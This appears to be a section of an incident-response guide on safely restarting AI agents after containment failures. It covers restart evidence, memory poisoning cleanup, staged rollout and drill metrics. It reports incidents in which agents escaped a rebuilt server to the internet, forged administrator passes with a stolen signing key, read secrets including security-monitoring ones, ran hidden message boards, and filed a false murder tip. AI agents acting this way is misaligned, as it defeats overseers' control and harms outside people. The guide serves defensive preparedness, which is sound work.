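After a few days of manual work, the factory has a backlog and tired staff, and its managers want the agents back. NIST, NSA and CISA call their seventh practice "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". Verifying that a block still holds isn't enough if the agents can find a way around it, so the factory also needs to strengthen containment.

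### Conditions for a restart

The person who approves a restart should see evidence for each condition below, not just a statement that someone has met it.

| Condition | Evidence | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff know the route of spread or have blocked it** | A replay of the incident that stops at the new check | In a test copy, the agents read the $1.20 price and a rule holds the order |
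| **Staff have replaced the credentials** | Every old credential fails | Each agent has its own new bank login |
| **Staff have cleaned or rebuilt memory and shared files** | A backup from before the failure, or a list of what they removed | No entry relies on the wrong price |
| **Staff have reconciled unfinished transactions** | Internal records match those of outsiders | The ledger agrees with the bank and all the suppliers |
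| **A named person approves** | A signed record of the time, the permissions granted and any objections | The operations director signs after hearing from the technical lead |

A replay shows only that the old route is closed. The server OpenAI rebuilt in early July blocked the paths agents had used to take control of the old one, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. But agents reached the internet through a different flaw less than 47 hours after the new server came online. Testers should therefore also look for new routes before a restart. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to have both people and AI systems attack new controls before relying on them, but to use AI only where it could not harm critical systems if it went further than intended.

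Staff should replace every credential that the agents could have read, because the logs may not show every one they took. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and then began a wider replacement as a precaution. The machines that store the credentials have to be clean first, or an agent that still has access can read the new ones.

Reconciliation has to cover work people did during the suspension. If the buyer ordered 5,000 seals by phone and nobody entered the order, the planning agent will calculate a shortage and order them again.

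The approver should be someone who can refuse a restart and whose results don't depend on clearing the backlog. For a level 1 or 2 incident, the incident commander is probably senior enough. An executive should approve a restart after a more serious incident.

### Why saved memory can bring the fault back

Agents often save their notes and unfinished plans so they can continue after an interruption. If staff restart them from that saved state, any mistakes in it carry over. Chen and colleagues use the term memory poisoning for corrupted stored data that influences later behaviour. Their review found that research on protecting the integrity of agents' memory is weak, so staff can't count on a proven tool for cleaning it.

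Staff need to restore shared memory from a backup made before the failure started. Suppose the factory backs up shared memory at 8:55 and 9:30, and the wrong price arrived at 9:00. Staff deleted the note about the price by 10:05, but the 9:30 backup would restore it, so they need the 8:55 backup. If investigators later find that the failure started earlier, staff may have to use an older one.

Deleting the original note isn't enough either, because agents will have drawn conclusions from it. The shared memory might contain these entries:

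| Entry | Based on | Relies on the wrong price? |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** A seal costs $1.20 | The supplier's price file | Yes |
| **2.** Other suppliers charge about $12 | Last month's invoices | No |
| **3.** This supplier is 90% cheaper | Entries 1 and 2 | Yes |
| **4.** The factory uses 5,000 seals a month | Production records | No |
| **5.** Buy eight months' supply now | Entries 3 and 4 | Yes |
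| **6.** Reserve shelf space for 40,000 seals | Entry 5 | Yes |

A search for "$1.20" finds only entry 1. If each entry lists its sources, a simple program can follow them and find the other three. Otherwise, staff should discard everything written since 9:00 and rebuild it from invoices and production records.

Searching by hand is unreliable when the error has spread widely. If 20 entries rely on it and staff have a 90% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Rebuilding loses some good notes, but replacing them is usually easier than making up another $48,000 loss.

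Staff should also start new sessions instead of resuming old ones. An agent on a long task may keep a summary of its earlier work, and that summary can still contain the same error after staff clean the shared memory.

A model's weights can also retain a habit learned in training. The agents that set up the new message board at OpenAI on 8 July ran on a model trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. Deleting the old messages by rebuilding the server did not change what the model had learned. A company that trains models on its agents' logs should therefore exclude an incident's logs from the training data, unless it is using them to teach the model what not to do.

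### What was running at OpenAI on 19 July

On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had not restarted anything after the attack, because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It had last restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. ExploitGym runs were active on 19 July, but OpenAI does not say when they began, so they may have started before or after the attack.

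The rebuilt server was also still in use, and anyone on the network could read part of its storage without logging in. Earlier agents had left material there that included an encrypted copy of the server's signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging access passes. The server uses this key to confirm that a pass is genuine. Agents in a separate test, running on a different unreleased model, found the material and forged an administrator's pass. The server accepted it, so the key evidently still worked. The material probably came from the 13 July incident, when agents stole a signing key from the server.

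These agents could forge a new pass at any time, so they didn't need to hide a program on the server. Even with their accounts deleted, they could have got back in until somebody replaced the key.

In the five and a half hours between the first alert and the start of the suspension, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of one of the machines the server ran on.

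OpenAI says the agents' activity against its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. The 19 July agents used what earlier agents had left behind, but OpenAI does not say that the attack prompted them to act. Only OpenAI has described this event, which METR's review did not cover.

OpenAI was much more thorough the second time. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began to rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed the server software from the research environment. It decides separately for each kind of work whether models may run again. Those that do have limits on their network access and instructions, and are subject to monitoring and review. OpenAI kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically allow less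 risky cybersecurity tests to resume.

### Returning in stages

Even if the factory meets every condition, staff may have missed a fault. Restarting the agents gradually limits the damage it can do. The stages below are an example.

| Stage | What the agents may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Replay** | Work in a test copy with no outside access | They handle 300 past orders, including the faulty one, without a serious error |
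| **2. Advice** | Read live data and suggest orders, which the buyer places | The buyer can explain every price for a week |
| **3. Small orders** | Order from two suppliers, up to $1,000 at a time, with a person approving each payment | Two weeks pass, including one monthly stock plan |
| **4. Half the parts** | Use their normal limits for half of the factory's parts | A month's records match those of the bank and suppliers |
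| **5. Full service** | Handle all parts, with the new price rule still in place | |

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. If a fault appears at random in a share *f* of cases, the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *f*).

For a fault in 1% of orders, *n* is 299. Twenty orders would reveal it only 18% of the time, so an afternoon without errors is weak evidence that the fault is gone. A factory that places 60 orders a week would need five weeks to reach 299, so most of the cases should be past orders replayed in a test copy. The later stages are still necessary because a replay can't show how suppliers or other live systems will respond.

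Time matters as well as the number of cases. A monthly job may still contain the old price, and three busy weeks of orders would not reveal it.

The rule for stopping again has to exist before the agents return, when nobody is yet defending the restart. The gateway should block all outside actions automatically if:

- an agent uses a value that staff removed
- an agent sends a message outside its permitted channels
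- a payment does not match the bank's list
- the monitors or the gateway's own logs go silent for five minutes.

After any of these, the agents need a new approval. For an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong delivery date, going back one stage is enough. The approval for each stage should also expire on a fixed date, so that the agents don't gain wider permissions just because everyone was busy.

### Anthropic's evaluations without the internet

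In October 2026, after the visa applications and the false murder tip, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet. It will restore access only once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The evaluations could continue without the internet, so the company suspended one tool across many agents.

Anthropic's condition is good because a company can test it. Staff could plant forbidden actions in a sealed copy of the web and count how many the monitors catch. The formula above shows that the monitors would have to catch 59 out of 59 for staff to be 95% confident that the monitors miss no more than 5%. The planted actions also need to differ from the known incidents, since a monitor tuned to visa forms might miss a hotel booking.

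A monitor may still catch an action too late to prevent it. The false tip was a single form, and a monitor that noticed it a minute later would only have shortened the delay before Anthropic told the police. A stricter condition for restarting would also require a gateway that holds any form an agent tries to send to a real website. Waiting for that gateway would mean testing without the live internet, which is less realistic and may miss behaviour that appears only online.

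The monitors also need checking, because they are mostly AI systems themselves. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The October practices caution against relying on AI systems alone. People could review a random sample of what the monitors passed as harmless.

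### Six exercises and how to measure them

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill is much more useful if it produces a number that staff can compare with the result of the previous drill. The targets here are examples.

| Exercise | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Discussion** | Share of decisions for which the group names the right person within two minutes | 100% |
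| **Deliberate fault in a test copy** | Time from the fault to the first alarm, and the number of agents affected by then | 5 minutes, 3 agents |
| **Timed suspension** | Time from the order to confirmed suspension, and the share of running copies found | 10 minutes, 100% |
| **Evidence recovery** | Messages recovered divided by messages sent | 99% |
| **A shift worked by hand** | Correct cases per person per hour, and the share of planted errors caught | 6 cases, 90% |
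| **Notice to real contacts** | Time until a person who can act replies | 30 minutes |

**Discussion exercises** are the cheapest kind of rehearsal. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. Google's engineers often re-create their own past incidents in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. A company without suitable incidents can use another company's. For example, the leader could describe what OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June, ask the group whether to stop the run, and then tell them what happened next.

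CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours discussing a security incident involving an AI system. It held another that September and drew on both for a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. The exercises tested cooperation between organisations, which a company cannot rehearse alone, but a discussion can't show whether revoking a credential stops it from working.

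Staff can test the monitors by introducing deliberate faults, such as a wrong price in the test copy's supplier file, without telling the people on duty. The test copy needs its own credentials and must have no route to live systems. Otherwise the exercise could have real effects, as with Anthropic's practice visa form.

In a **timed suspension** drill, the clock stops only when outside records confirm that the agents have stopped. The organiser can start one extra agent that is missing from the official list and see whether staff find it. Staff should also report their slowest time. If five drills take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40 minutes, the median is five minutes, but the next incident may happen under conditions like those of the 40-minute drill, such as on a Sunday.

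Measuring evidence recovery requires an independent count of the messages sent. For example, test agents could send 1,000 numbered messages before staff suspend them. If investigators recover 940, the recovery rate is 94%. That would be a poor result if the missing 60 were all from the last minute before the suspension, so staff should also calculate the rate for the last five minutes.

**A manual shift** should last long enough for people to get tired and to need information that only the agents normally use.

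Test notices should include the word "exercise" in the subject line and first sentence. Staff should arrange them with authorities in advance, since an unexpected test could distract officials from a real incident.

AWS warns that organisations often test each component's recovery but never all of them together, and then discover the gaps in a real incident. Once a year, the factory could combine the exercises: a planted price sets off an alarm, staff suspend the agents and save the logs, the buyer takes over, and the bank gets a test notice. AWS's five-level readiness scale places discussing the manual procedures at level three and running them from start to finish in a test environment at level four.

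AWS also finds that organizations often file reports on past incidents without changing any procedure. A seventh measure could therefore be the share of problems found in one exercise that staff fix before the next.

### How many organisations have tested a plan

No published survey seems to show how many organisations have tested a response plan for failures of their own agents, but more guidance is available. *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre released a detailed framework in July. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treated comprehensive emergency protocols for such incidents as still to be developed.

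The nearest recent figures come from a SANS survey covering factories and utilities, described in Zorz (2026), *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours, and security chiefs were more confident than engineers that operations would survive an attack. The survey concerns cyberattacks on industrial equipment, so it is weak evidence about an office that uses agents. Respondents also reported what they believed they could do, and the disagreement between chiefs and engineers is a reason to doubt some of the answers. SANS sells security training, so it has an interest in showing that organisations are unprepared.

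A single case offers firmer evidence of what happens without rehearsal. CISA investigated a break-in at a US federal agency and found that the agency had never tested or exercised its response plan and did not review its security alerts continuously. One case can't establish how common this is, but it shows that having a written plan is a poor measure of readiness. A better survey would ask organisations when they last timed a suspension and how long it took.
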